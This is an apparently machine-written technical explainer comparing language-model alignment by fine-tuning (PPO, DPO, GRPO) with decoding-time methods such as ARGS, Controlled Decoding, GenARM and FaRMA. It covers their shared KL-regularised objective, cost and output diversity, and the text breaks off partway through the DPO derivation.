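# Aligning language models by fine-tuning or by decoding: cost, adaptability and output diversity

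## Two ways to align a language model, and the distribution both aim for

A language model is a neural network that generates text one small piece at a time. Its first and longest stage of training uses a vast body of existing text and makes it good at continuing a passage plausibly, but a plausible continuation can still be a poor answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only this first training, gave the right name but continued with executive orders, a convention on plant varieties and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which was also trained on human preferences, named George W. Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Aligning a language model, in this sense, means shifting its responses towards the ones people prefer.

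Developers can make that shift by fine-tuning, which means training the model further to change its weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. Preferred kinds of response then become more probable for every later prompt. Common techniques include PPO, a form of reinforcement learning; DPO, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse responses; and LoRA, which confines the changes to a small set of added weights.

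Decoding-time alignment leaves the model's weights unchanged and intervenes during generation. The simplest version, best-of-n, generates n complete responses and returns the one with the highest score. Guided decoding instead uses the score to adjust the choice of each token or short block of tokens. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) calls the two approaches training-time and test-time alignment, and both pairs of names are common.

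### From a prompt to a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. After "The capital of France is", the token for "Paris" might get a probability of 0.9 and the token for "a" 0.02. A decoding rule then selects one token and appends it to the text, and the network computes new probabilities for the next position. This repeats until the rule selects a special end token or the response reaches a length limit.

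Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always yields the same response. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so the response varies from run to run. Many systems also divide the scores by a sampling temperature before the softmax. A low temperature favours the most probable tokens, and a high one makes the probabilities more even. Decoding-time alignment adds information about which response people would like better, which none of these decoding rules contains.

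Because the model produces tokens in sequence, the probability of a whole response is a product. If the first token has probability 0.6 and the second, given the first, has probability 0.5, the two together have probability 0.3. In symbols, for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already in place. A model thus defines a probability for every possible response to a prompt, and alignment of either kind replaces that distribution with another. The distribution one starts from, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, belongs to the reference model. This is seldom the raw product of the first training: in the usual sequence, developers have already trained it on examples of good answers, so that it responds to questions instead of merely continuing them.

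### Reward models

Both approaches need a measure of what people prefer. That measure comes from a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for better responses.

The training data for it consists of comparisons, since people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. A person asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so the user should check a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, and that choice is one data point.

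To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with a small layer that produces one number. This layer takes as input the network's internal summary of the prompt and response, often the one at the last token. In LLaMA 7B, that summary is a list of 4,096 numbers.

A formula has to connect these numbers to the choices people made. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and makes the probability of preferring one response over another depend only on the difference between their rewards. Writing $y_w$ for the response the person preferred and $y_l$ for the other,

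$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A difference of zero means a coin toss. A difference of 0.2 means that people pick the higher-scoring response about 55% of the time, and a difference of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights so that the choices in the data become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of the Bradley-Terry loss,

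$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If the model scores the preferred response 2 points higher than the other response, the loss on that pair is 0.13. If the preferred response scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and the next update raises its score relative to the other.

The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so the absolute level of a reward has no meaning. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a given prompt would not change how well the reward model fits the data. The formula also assumes that everyone shares one scale of quality. Liu and colleagues point out that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring those differences can bias the reward. Any method that uses the reward inherits that bias.

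### The objective that both approaches share

One might simply look for the model with the highest average reward. That model would put all its probability on the top-scoring response to each prompt, and since a reward model is only an estimate, the top score may well belong to a response that exploits one of its errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

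$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the new model $\pi$ generates. The second contains the KL divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over responses from the new model. It equals zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the new model favours responses that the reference model rarely gives. Beta sets the weight of this penalty, so a smaller beta lets the reward count for more. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the model among the kinds of text on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in the output.

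The objective is now also used outside the setting it came from. Much recent training rewards a model for mathematics or code that a program can check, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses the same expression for human preferences and for checkable answers, and treats the source of the reward as the only difference between them.

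Its solution has an exact formula, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in a few lines. Fix one prompt and drop it from the notation. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right].$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$ and dividing by whatever total makes the results add up to one:

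$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

With this definition, the bracket equals $\log(\pi(y)/\pi^*(y)) - \log Z$, and the sum becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z$. The $\log Z$ term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$.

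The aligned probability of a response is proportional to its reference probability times the exponential of its reward divided by beta. *Lecture 10*, which accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book, calls this distribution a "reward-tilted reference". A large beta keeps it close to the reference, while a small beta concentrates probability on the highest-reward responses. If the reference model gives a response zero probability, the aligned probability is also zero, however high the reward.

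*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a second derivation, using a Lagrange multiplier, that shows why the optimal distribution does not put all its probability on the single best response. At the optimum, the reward minus beta times the log-ratio of new to old probability is the same for every response. Raising the probability of a good response further would add more penalty than reward.

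The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution of statistical physics and to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. The paper says that language-model researchers largely rediscovered the formula.

### Two approximations of one target

Alignment takes further work even with an exact solution, because the solution depends on $Z$, a sum over every possible response to the prompt. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ strings of 100 tokens, and computing $Z$ would require a probability from the reference model and a score from the reward model for each one. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) calls the sum intractable for this reason, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating it takes a lot of computation.

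Comparing the target probabilities of two given responses doesn't require $Z$, because it cancels in the ratio. Generating from the target is harder, even one token at a time. The exact target probability of the next token depends on the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over all the ways the reference model might finish the response after that token, but an ordinary reward model scores only finished responses. Xu and colleagues identify the lack of next-token rewards as the central difficulty of guided decoding.

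Fine-tuning avoids computing the sum $Z$ by training a network whose ordinary output comes close to the target $\pi^*$. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) prove in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a gradient step on the shared objective also reduces the KL divergence between the current model and $\pi^*$.

Decoding-time methods keep the reference model frozen and estimate the tilt separately for each prompt. The clearest example is soft best-of-n, which draws n responses from the reference model and returns one at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. A sum over the n samples thus replaces the sum over all responses. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, prove that as n grows, the output distribution converges to the same $\pi^*$ that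 fine-tuning approximates, provided that rewards are bounded and both methods use the same reward and $\beta$.

That theorem is the strongest reason to treat the two approaches as alternative ways of doing the same job, but it describes a limit that real methods fall short of in different ways. PPO and related methods optimise surrogates for the objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* acknowledges, and a finite network may be unable to represent the target distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when the network cannot represent the target, a small beta can drive training towards a few correct outputs, a narrower distribution than the target. This is a qualitative prediction from theory. Decoding with a small n stays too close to the reference model, because it can choose only among the few outputs that model produced.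 Ordinary best-of-n always returns the highest-scoring output and has no beta, so n alone determines how strongly it favours high scores.

### What beta does to two good answers

Suppose a prompt has two acceptable answers, A and B. The reference model gives each one half the time, and the reward model scores A higher by 0.2. Since the starting probabilities are equal, A is $\exp(0.2/\beta)$ times as probable as B under the target distribution.

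| Beta | Odds of A to B | Split under the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 to 1 | 55/45 |
| 0.5 | 1.49 to 1 | 60/40 |
| 0.1 | 7.39 to 1 | 88/12 |
| 0.05 | 54.6 to 1 | 98/2 |

The beta values 0.5 and 0.1 are realistic, since Rafailov and colleagues used 0.5 for summarisation and 0.1 as their default elsewhere. But the effect of a given beta depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling both beta and the rewards leaves the target distribution unchanged.

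With a beta of 0.1 and rewards of 0.2 for A and 0 for B, the best split is 88/12. Leaving the split at 50/50 gives an average reward of 0.1 with no penalty. Always answering A gives a reward of 0.2 but a penalty of 0.069, which leaves 0.131. The 88/12 split gives an average reward of 0.176 and a penalty of 0.033, which leaves 0.143, the highest of the three.

Soft best-of-n approaches this split from below as the number of samples grows. At the same beta, it gives 69/31 with two samples, 81/19 with four and 85/15 with eight. Ordinary best-of-n with three samples happens to give 87.5/12.5, which is close to the target, but with more samples it overshoots.

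Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of 0.2 corresponds to people preferring A 55% of the time. At a beta of 0.1, the target turns that slight majority into 88%. Users gain if A is slightly better for everyone. But if 45% of them would have preferred B, or if the 0.2 is noise in the reward model, the output loses variety for little or no benefit. The effect grows fast because the ratio between the two probabilities is exponential in the reward difference. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of a beta of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, and a reward difference of 0.1, which together make the higher-reward answer about $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other.

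The target distribution also depends on the reference model's probabilities. When two answers earn equal rewards, as correct answers to a mathematics problem usually do, the target keeps their reference ratio at every beta, so an unusual correct solution becomes no more likely relative to a common one. When the better answer starts out rare, lowering beta can first even out the two probabilities and then make the better answer more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated such a case, with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and a reference model that gave the weaker answer nearly seven times the probability of the stronger. According to the formula, the preference should switch at a beta of about 0.13, and in the simulation it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

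As beta falls, the target distribution concentrates on the highest-scoring responses. Some loss of variety therefore comes from the objective itself, and neither fine-tuning nor decoding avoids it by approximating the objective well, even with unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation. In practice, the two approaches differ in how closely they match people's actual preferences, how much computing they need to do so, how much work a developer must repeat when the reward function changes, and how varied and coherent the responses remain.

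## The case for aligning at decoding time

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li argue in *ARGS* (2024) that PPO training is expensive and unstable, and that developers must repeat it whenever they change the reward model. Decoding-time alignment uses the reward model only during generation, so developers can change it without another PPO run. Small institutions and businesses that lack the hardware for large-scale training could then adapt an existing model to their own needs.

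In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe a trade-off between efficiency and flexibility. A fine-tuned model generates at its normal speed, but it has been trained on one reward, which leaves little room to configure the reward afterwards. A developer who uses a frozen model with a separate scoring network can wait to choose the reward until someone sends a prompt. This approach also suits developers who can run a model but cannot change it.

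Xu and colleagues add that people's preferences differ and sometimes conflict. In their example, a user asks how to post a tweet that seems to come from the president. A model fine-tuned for helpfulness gave instructions, and a model fine-tuned for harmlessness refused. Their own decoding method, which used one guide model for each preference and weighted the two equally, produced a response that warned of the legal risk and suggested a parody account. To change the balance, a developer would only have to adjust the two weights, whereas reinforcement learning would require training the model again. Xu and colleagues also paired a 7-billion-parameter guide model with a 70-billion-parameter language model, so that the developer doesn't have to train the larger one.

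Aligning at decoding time still requires some training. Khanov and colleagues prepared a reference model and a reward model in the usual way, and avoided only optimising the language model against that reward and repeating that step later. In exchange, the reward model has to run while every response is being generated.

### How ARGS chooses each token

ARGS, short for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search, follows the same short procedure for every token:

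1. The frozen language model computes probabilities for the next token, and ARGS keeps the k most probable candidates.
2. For each candidate, the reward model scores the prompt, the response so far and the candidate as a single text.
3. ARGS adds w times this reward to the language model's own score for the candidate.
4. ARGS takes the candidate with the highest total, or samples one from a softmax over the totals. It appends the chosen token to the text and returns to the first step.

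With the log-probability as the language model's score, the total for a candidate $v$ is

$$s(v) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + w\, r(x, y_{<t}, v).$$

Suppose a response about job interviews has reached "Before the interview, you should", and k is 3. With invented probabilities and rewards, the totals might look like this:

| Candidate | Reference probability | Reward | Total at w = 1.5 | Total at w = 4 |
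|---|---|---|---|---|
| relax | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.39 | 0.11 |
| practise | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.30 | 1.20 |
| research | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.95 | 1.30 |

Greedy decoding without a reward would choose "relax". At a weight of 1.5, the reward changes the choice to "practise", and at 4 to "research", which the language model gave a fifth of the probability of "relax". If ARGS samples at a temperature of 1 instead of taking the top score, the weight of 1.5 gives the three tokens probabilities of about 38%, 41% and 21%. A token outside the k candidates cannot be chosen, however high its reward. This limits the number of calls to the reward model and excludes tokens to which the language model gives low probability. In Khanov and colleagues' tests, 10 candidates did almost as well as 40.

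Their main experiment used LLaMA-7B and a dataset of conversations in which crowd workers had picked the more helpful and harmless of two replies. With w at 1.5 and k at 10, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding. For a prompt about how to put on a musical Christmas light show, greedy decoding produced a reply with three questions about how many strings of lights the user wanted to connect. ARGS, here with 40 candidates, produced a reply that recommended kinds of lights, power strips and a test run.

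GPT-4 compared responses to 300 prompts, and ARGS won or tied against greedy decoding in 64.33% of cases. The figure was 54.33% against top-k sampling, which draws at random from the most probable tokens. Because that figure includes ties, ARGS has at best a small advantage over top-k sampling.

As the weight w increased, the average reward rose to a peak and then fell, even though the same reward model guided the choice of tokens and scored the responses. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large weight favours tokens that score well immediately, at the expense of the response as a whole.

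### ARGS against PPO and DPO

Khanov and colleagues compared ARGS with fine-tuning on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains 349,000 training comparisons. They used OPT-1.3b as the language model and the smaller OPT-350m as the reward model. PPO and DPO started from the same fine-tuned OPT-1.3b that ARGS used without further training.

| Method | Average reward | Diversity | Coherence |
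|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 5.98 | 0.322 | 0.390 |
| PPO | 5.88 | 0.247 | 0.264 |
| DPO | 5.65 | 0.096 | 0.372 |

Diversity here means how little a single response repeats itself, and coherence means how closely it matches its prompt. ARGS ranks first in every column, but Khanov and colleagues claim only that its reward is comparable to PPO's, and the margin of 0.10 supports no stronger claim.

The reward column also favours ARGS for a reason unrelated to quality. The reward model, OPT-350m, guided ARGS at every token and then scored the finished responses, so any scoring error that ARGS exploited would count as an improvement. PPO could exploit such errors too, because it trained against the same reward model, but DPO could not, because it learns directly from the preference comparisons. As a separate check, GPT-4 rated ARGS as good as or better than PPO in 72.33% of comparisons.

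The experiment is also old and small. OPT dates from 2022, and Llama 3.1 405B has about 300 times as many parameters as OPT-1.3b. The DPO model's very low diversity may be due to that one training run as much as to the method. The result showed that guided decoding could compete with fine-tuning at this scale, which was new at the time, but it is weak evidence about the models people use now.

### Scoring an unfinished response

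The main technical objection is to the second step of the procedure, where a reward model built for complete responses has to score unfinished ones. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model can minimise the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses and still give any score to an unfinished one.

The proof treats the reward of a response as a sum of contributions from its tokens. Training constrains only the sum. If a three-token response has a reward of 5, the contributions could be 1, 2 and 2, or 0, 0 and 5, or −10, 3 and 12. All of these fit the data equally well, but they give the first token a score of 1, 0 or −10. If every contribution except the last is zero, the guided model behaves exactly like the reference model until the final token.

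This theorem describes only what the loss permits. A real network has seen complete responses of many lengths, and what it learned from them could carry over to openings. Rashid and colleagues tested this on 40 pairs of summaries. They cut a quarter of the pairs at 25% of their length, a quarter at 50% and a quarter at 75%, and left the rest whole. Two people then chose the more promising summary in each pair. A reward model for complete responses agreed with them on 80% of the whole pairs, but on only 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened ones, which is about chance. The drop is suggestive at most, because there were only roughly ten pairs at each length.

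Newer measurements indicate that reward models score how good a partial response looks, whereas guided decoding needs a prediction of how good the finished response will be. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared only the openings of paired responses with a known preference. Reward models scored the preferred response's opening higher in 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens. No scorer could reach 100%, because a good response and a bad one may start in much the same way. The scores were far from random, since the same reward models agreed more than 65% of the time with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, which served as proxies for human judges and rated the openings without considering how the responses continued. But at 5 tokens, the judges' preference between openings matched the preference between complete responses less than 45% of the time.

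This would explain why ARGS tends to help somewhat but unreliably. Xie and colleagues found that it raised the average reward of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 2.61 to 2.72. When Rashid and colleagues applied it to English-to-German translation, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 31.7 to 29.4. The standard errors were above 3 points, so that fall could be chance. Xu and colleagues observed that ARGS often produced gibberish as responses grew longer. The proposed remedies all replace the reward model's score for the text so far with an estimate of where the text is heading.

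### Predicting the final reward

Controlled Decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues, uses a value function. The value of an unfinished response is the average reward it would receive if the reference model completed it many times by ordinary sampling:

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{endings} \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

If an opening leads to a reward of 3 in half its completions and 1 in the other half, its value is the average, 2. Sampling many completions for each candidate token would take too long, so Mudgal and colleagues train a guide model, which they call a prefix scorer, to predict the value.

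They describe two ways to train it. In the simpler one, which they call CD-FUDGE after an earlier method, the reference model writes a complete response, which receives a reward. The guide model then learns to predict that reward from every point in the response, with squared error as its loss. A single completion is a noisy sample of what might have followed, but the mean reward is the prediction with the lowest average squared error, so over many responses the guide model learns the expected reward.

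Their second method, CD-Q, trains the guide model to predict a value at every position in a response. The value of a finished response is its actual reward, and the value of an unfinished one is the average value after one more token, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. Developers can train the guide model on responses they already have, but they still need the reference model to supply the probabilities.

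At decoding time, the guide model can act on each token, with the rule

$$\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, \exp\!\big(\lambda V(x, y_{<t}, v)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ takes the place of $1/\beta$. It can also act on blocks. The reference model then writes several possible continuations of, say, four tokens each, and the decoder keeps the one with the highest value and repeats the process from there. With blocks as long as whole responses, this is best-of-n. With shorter blocks, a user can start reading before the response is complete. The blockwise version needs only samples from the reference model, whereas the tokenwise rule needs its probabilities.

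The definition of $V$ ties the guide model to one reference model, since another model would finish the same text differently. Rashid and colleagues conclude that developers have to retrain the guide for each new language model. Mudgal and colleagues report that in their experiments the benefits carried over to a model that had not been used to train the guide. Both can be right if the new model and the reference model tend to finish a text in similar ways.

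### Training on partial responses

Rashid and colleagues prefer to fix the reward model itself. They cut both responses in a comparison to the same length, keep the original label, and train on the shortened pair with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, repeating this at many different lengths. No one has judged the fragments, so the label means only that one fragment came from the better response. The difference between the trained scores of two openings therefore gives the probability, in the preference data, that a response with the first opening beats a response with the second.

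In one test, GPT2-large used the PARGS method to summarize Reddit posts, and a separate reward model graded the summaries. PARGS averaged a reward of 2.36, compared with 1.57 for ARGS and 0.32 for Controlled Decoding, with standard errors of 0.20 to 0.33. In a dialogue task with Llama-2-7b, its lead over ARGS shrank to 0.09, well within the error. PARGS also raised the German translation score to 33.2, while ARGS lowered it.

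A year later, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticised this approach themselves in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*. Preferences between shortened responses depend on which full responses happen to be in the dataset. For example, a prompt might have four known responses, where the best and the two worst begin with the same words and the second-best begins differently. If the dataset compares the second-best response with each of the others, it loses once and wins twice. When the responses are cut to their openings, the shared opening therefore wins one comparison and loses two. A reward model that fits these comparisons perfectly gives the shared opening a one-in-three chance of winning, and thus a lower score, even though the best response starts with it.

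Xie and colleagues raised the related concern that training on inherited labels can teach a reward model to favour fragments that people would dislike. Their method, SP-PRM, discards a shortened pair when a strong reward model for complete responses disagrees with the label, and gives more weight to pairs on which that model is confident. When a reward model trained this way replaced the original one in ARGS, the average reward of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 2.72 to 2.85. With GPT-4 as judge, the guided responses won or tied against unguided ones 55.33% of the time, up from 52.67%. These gains are modest, and the model is more recent than those used in most of this literature.

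### GenARM's next-token rewards

Xu and colleagues changed the form of the reward instead of its training data. The guide model in GenARM, which they call an autoregressive reward model, has the architecture of a language model and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The reward of a response is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

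Training uses ordinary comparisons between complete responses and raises the sum for the preferred one above the sum for the other. To generate a token, the decoder multiplies the reference model's probability by the guide model's probability raised to the power $1/\beta$, and rescales the results to add up to one:

$$\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\, \pi_r(v \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\beta}.$$

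Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the reference model favours the first by 70 to 30 while the guide favours the second by 60 to 40. At a beta of 1, the products of their probabilities are 0.28 and 0.18, so the first token has a 61% chance. At a beta of 0.5 the two tokens are nearly even, and at 0.25 the second has a 68% chance.

The theorem about arbitrary scores depended on being able to divide a total reward among the tokens in any way. GenARM prevents this because the guide model's probabilities must add up to one at each position. A set of total rewards, up to a constant for each prompt, corresponds to exactly one distribution over complete responses, and therefore to one set of next-token rewards. The guide model can still estimate these next-token rewards poorly from finite data.

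Xu and colleagues prove that this form of reward can express every preference. Subtracting the logarithm of the sum of $\exp(r)$ over all responses to the prompt from any reward function $r$ leaves the logarithm of a probability. The quantity subtracted is the same for every response, so it changes no comparison. However, their proof concerns distributions over complete responses. The decoder rescales its products at every token instead of once at the end, and the two procedures generally yield different distributions.

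In tests with LLaMA-7B on 300 prompts, GPT-4 rated GenARM's responses better than ARGS's in 65% of comparisons and worse in 26%. GenARM also performed about as well as DPO.

### FaRMA and the best possible ending

In their 2025 paper, Rashid and colleagues raise a different objection to Controlled Decoding, with a small counterexample. A response can open in one of two ways. After the risky opening, the reference model writes an ending with a reward of 6 half the time and an ending with a reward of −6 the other half. After the safe opening, it always ends with a reward of 4. The average for the risky opening is

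$$0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times (-6) = 0,$$

so Controlled Decoding ranks it below the safe opening, although the best response begins with it. Rashid and colleagues trace the fault to the reference model's part in the calculation. That model is what alignment is supposed to improve, they argue, so its habits should not determine the value of an opening.

Their alternative, FaRMA, sets the value of an unfinished response to the reward of its best possible ending. The risky opening then has a value of 6 and the safe one 4. Searching through all endings is impossible, so FaRMA trains its guide model so that the value of a text equals the highest value available after one more token. If this condition holds at every position, the reward of the best ending passes back to the beginning one token at a time. Training alternates between this condition and the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses.

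The condition requires the maximum over the entire vocabulary, which would be impractical if each candidate token needed a separate call to the guide model. FaRMA's guide model, like GenARM's, has one output for every token, so it scores them all in a single call. This also speeds up generation. With 10 candidates, ARGS made about 657 calls to the two models for an average summary, and FaRMA made about 107.

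On summaries by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, FaRMA had an average reward of 2.05, compared with 1.56 for PARGS, 1.46 for ARGS, 1.15 for Controlled Decoding and 0.98 for the unguided model. A separate reward model graded the summaries, and the standard errors were between 0.15 and 0.19. In dialogue with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the order was the same but the gaps were smaller. Rashid and colleagues did not include GenARM. Controlled Decoding scored lower than ARGS in both of their papers, even though, unlike ARGS, it has a well-defined value for every opening. They were comparing it with their own methods, so its low scores might partly reflect how they set it up.

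### Which value the target distribution requires

The counterexample does not hold if the decoder intervenes only once, at the opening, and the reference model then finishes by ordinary sampling. In that case, the average reward is the correct measure. The risky opening would yield 0 on average and the safe one 4, so the safe one is the better choice. FaRMA's value of 6 would be the wrong basis for that choice, because half of the responses with the risky opening would end at −6.

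Guided decoding, however, keeps steering after the opening is chosen. After the risky opening, the decoder chooses between endings worth 6 and −6, and at a beta of 1 even Controlled Decoding would pick the good ending nearly every time. But the value it assigns to the opening doesn't account for this later steering. Mudgal and colleagues' theorem concerns a separate problem for each token, in which a gain in expected reward is weighed against a KL penalty for that token alone. The plain average is exactly right for that problem, but they note that the problem is more restrictive than the objective for whole responses behind PPO and DPO.

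The target distribution $\pi^*$ of the shared objective depends instead on the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the reference model's endings. Expressed on the scale of the reward, the exact value is

$$V_\beta = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{endings} \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp(r/\beta)\big].$$

For the risky opening at a beta of 1, the average of $e^{6}$ and $e^{-6}$ is 201.7, whose logarithm is 5.31. That is higher than 4, so the target distribution favours the risky opening. The table shows the result of each valuation if the reference model chose the two openings equally often and the same rule also guided the choice of ending. The last column gives the average reward minus the KL penalty, the quantity that the shared objective maximises.

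| Valuation | Risky opening | Safe opening | Chance of choosing the risky opening | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward (Controlled Decoding) | 0 | 4 | 2% | 3.42 |
| Best ending (FaRMA) | 6 | 4 | 88% | 4.82 |
| Exact value | 5.31 | 4 | 79% | 4.85 |

GenARM would reach almost the same 88% as FaRMA if its guide model's log-probabilities matched these rewards perfectly. The guide's probability for an opening sums $\exp(r)$ over its endings without weighting them by how often the reference model generates them. Rescaling at every token and rescaling once differ by nine percentage points here.

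The plain average is therefore the wrong value for the KL-regularised target, and badly wrong in this example. How much the error matters depends on beta. The exact value of the risky opening is 5.93 at a beta of 0.1, 4.62 at 2 and 1.70 at 10, and it falls below the value of the safe opening once beta rises to just under 3. For large betas, the exact value is close to the average reward plus the variance of the reward divided by $2\beta$. Averaging works well when the rewards of the possible endings differ little compared with beta. It works worst near the start of a response, when a good and a bad ending are both still possible, and at the small betas that developers often use.

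But the exact value does not support Rashid and colleagues' remedy either. They hold that the value of an opening should be independent of the reference model, but the exact formula averages over that model's endings. Suppose the risky opening led to the reward of 6 once in a thousand times and to −6 otherwise. FaRMA would still value it at 6. At a beta of 1, the exact value would be −0.90, because steering the model towards an ending it almost never writes incurs a large KL penalty.

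Developers could train a guide model to estimate the exact value by having it predict $\exp(r/\beta)$ instead of the reward. When beta is small, though, a few endings with exceptionally high rewards dominate the average, and the training set may contain none of them. The guide model would also work only for the beta used in training, whereas users can apply a guide that predicts the average reward at any strength and change that strength from one response to the next.

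## The case for aligning by fine-tuning

Guided decoding and best-of-n add computation to every response, whereas fine-tuning does its extra computation before the model is deployed. Afterwards, the model makes one network call per token, as it did before alignment. Rashid and colleagues counted about 657 calls for the average summary with ARGS, and a fine-tuned model would need between 50 and 60 for a summary of the same length. The computation used in training is spread over every response the model generates.

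A fine-tuned model also has the same format and size as the reference model, so any program that can run the reference model can run the aligned one, with no guide model in memory and no special decoding procedure. A company that copies the weights to another data centre or to a laptop has an aligned model there too. A frozen model that depends on guided decoding loses its alignment when someone runs it with an ordinary decoder.

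### How PPO updates the weights

PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, repeats a cycle of four steps:

1. The model in training writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each complete response.
3. The training program subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the reference model.
4. It adjusts the weights so that tokens from better-than-expected responses become more probable and tokens from worse-than-expected ones less probable.

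The average score after this penalty is the shared objective from the first section, which Rafailov and colleagues say PPO usually maximizes.

To judge what is "better than expected", the fourth step uses a value network, usually another copy of the language model, that predicts the final reward at every token. In an example from Lambert's book, a response earns a reward of 0.73. The value network predicts 0.45 at the first token, and its prediction rises to 0.73 at the last. The advantage is the reward minus the prediction, so it is 0.28 at the first token and zero at the last. The early tokens therefore receive the largest increase in probability.

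PPO also limits how far one batch of samples can move the model. Let $\rho_t$ be the current probability of a token divided by its probability when the model sampled it, and $A_t$ the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10. Once its probability passes 0.12, that token no longer contributes to the update. To raise it further, the model has to generate new samples.

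This procedure uses four networks: the model in training, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. Training also needs memory for gradients and for the optimiser's running statistics. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that full fine-tuning needs roughly ten times as much hardware as generating text with the same model. Liu and colleagues attribute PPO's heavy computing requirements to its repeated sampling, weight updates and value estimates. But of the four networks, only the trained model is deployed.

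GRPO, a variant from DeepSeek, removes the value network. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation to get the advantage. If one of four responses gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful response then has an advantage of 1.73, and each of the others has −0.58.

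### How DPO avoids a separate reward model

DPO starts from the exact formula for the target distribution. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

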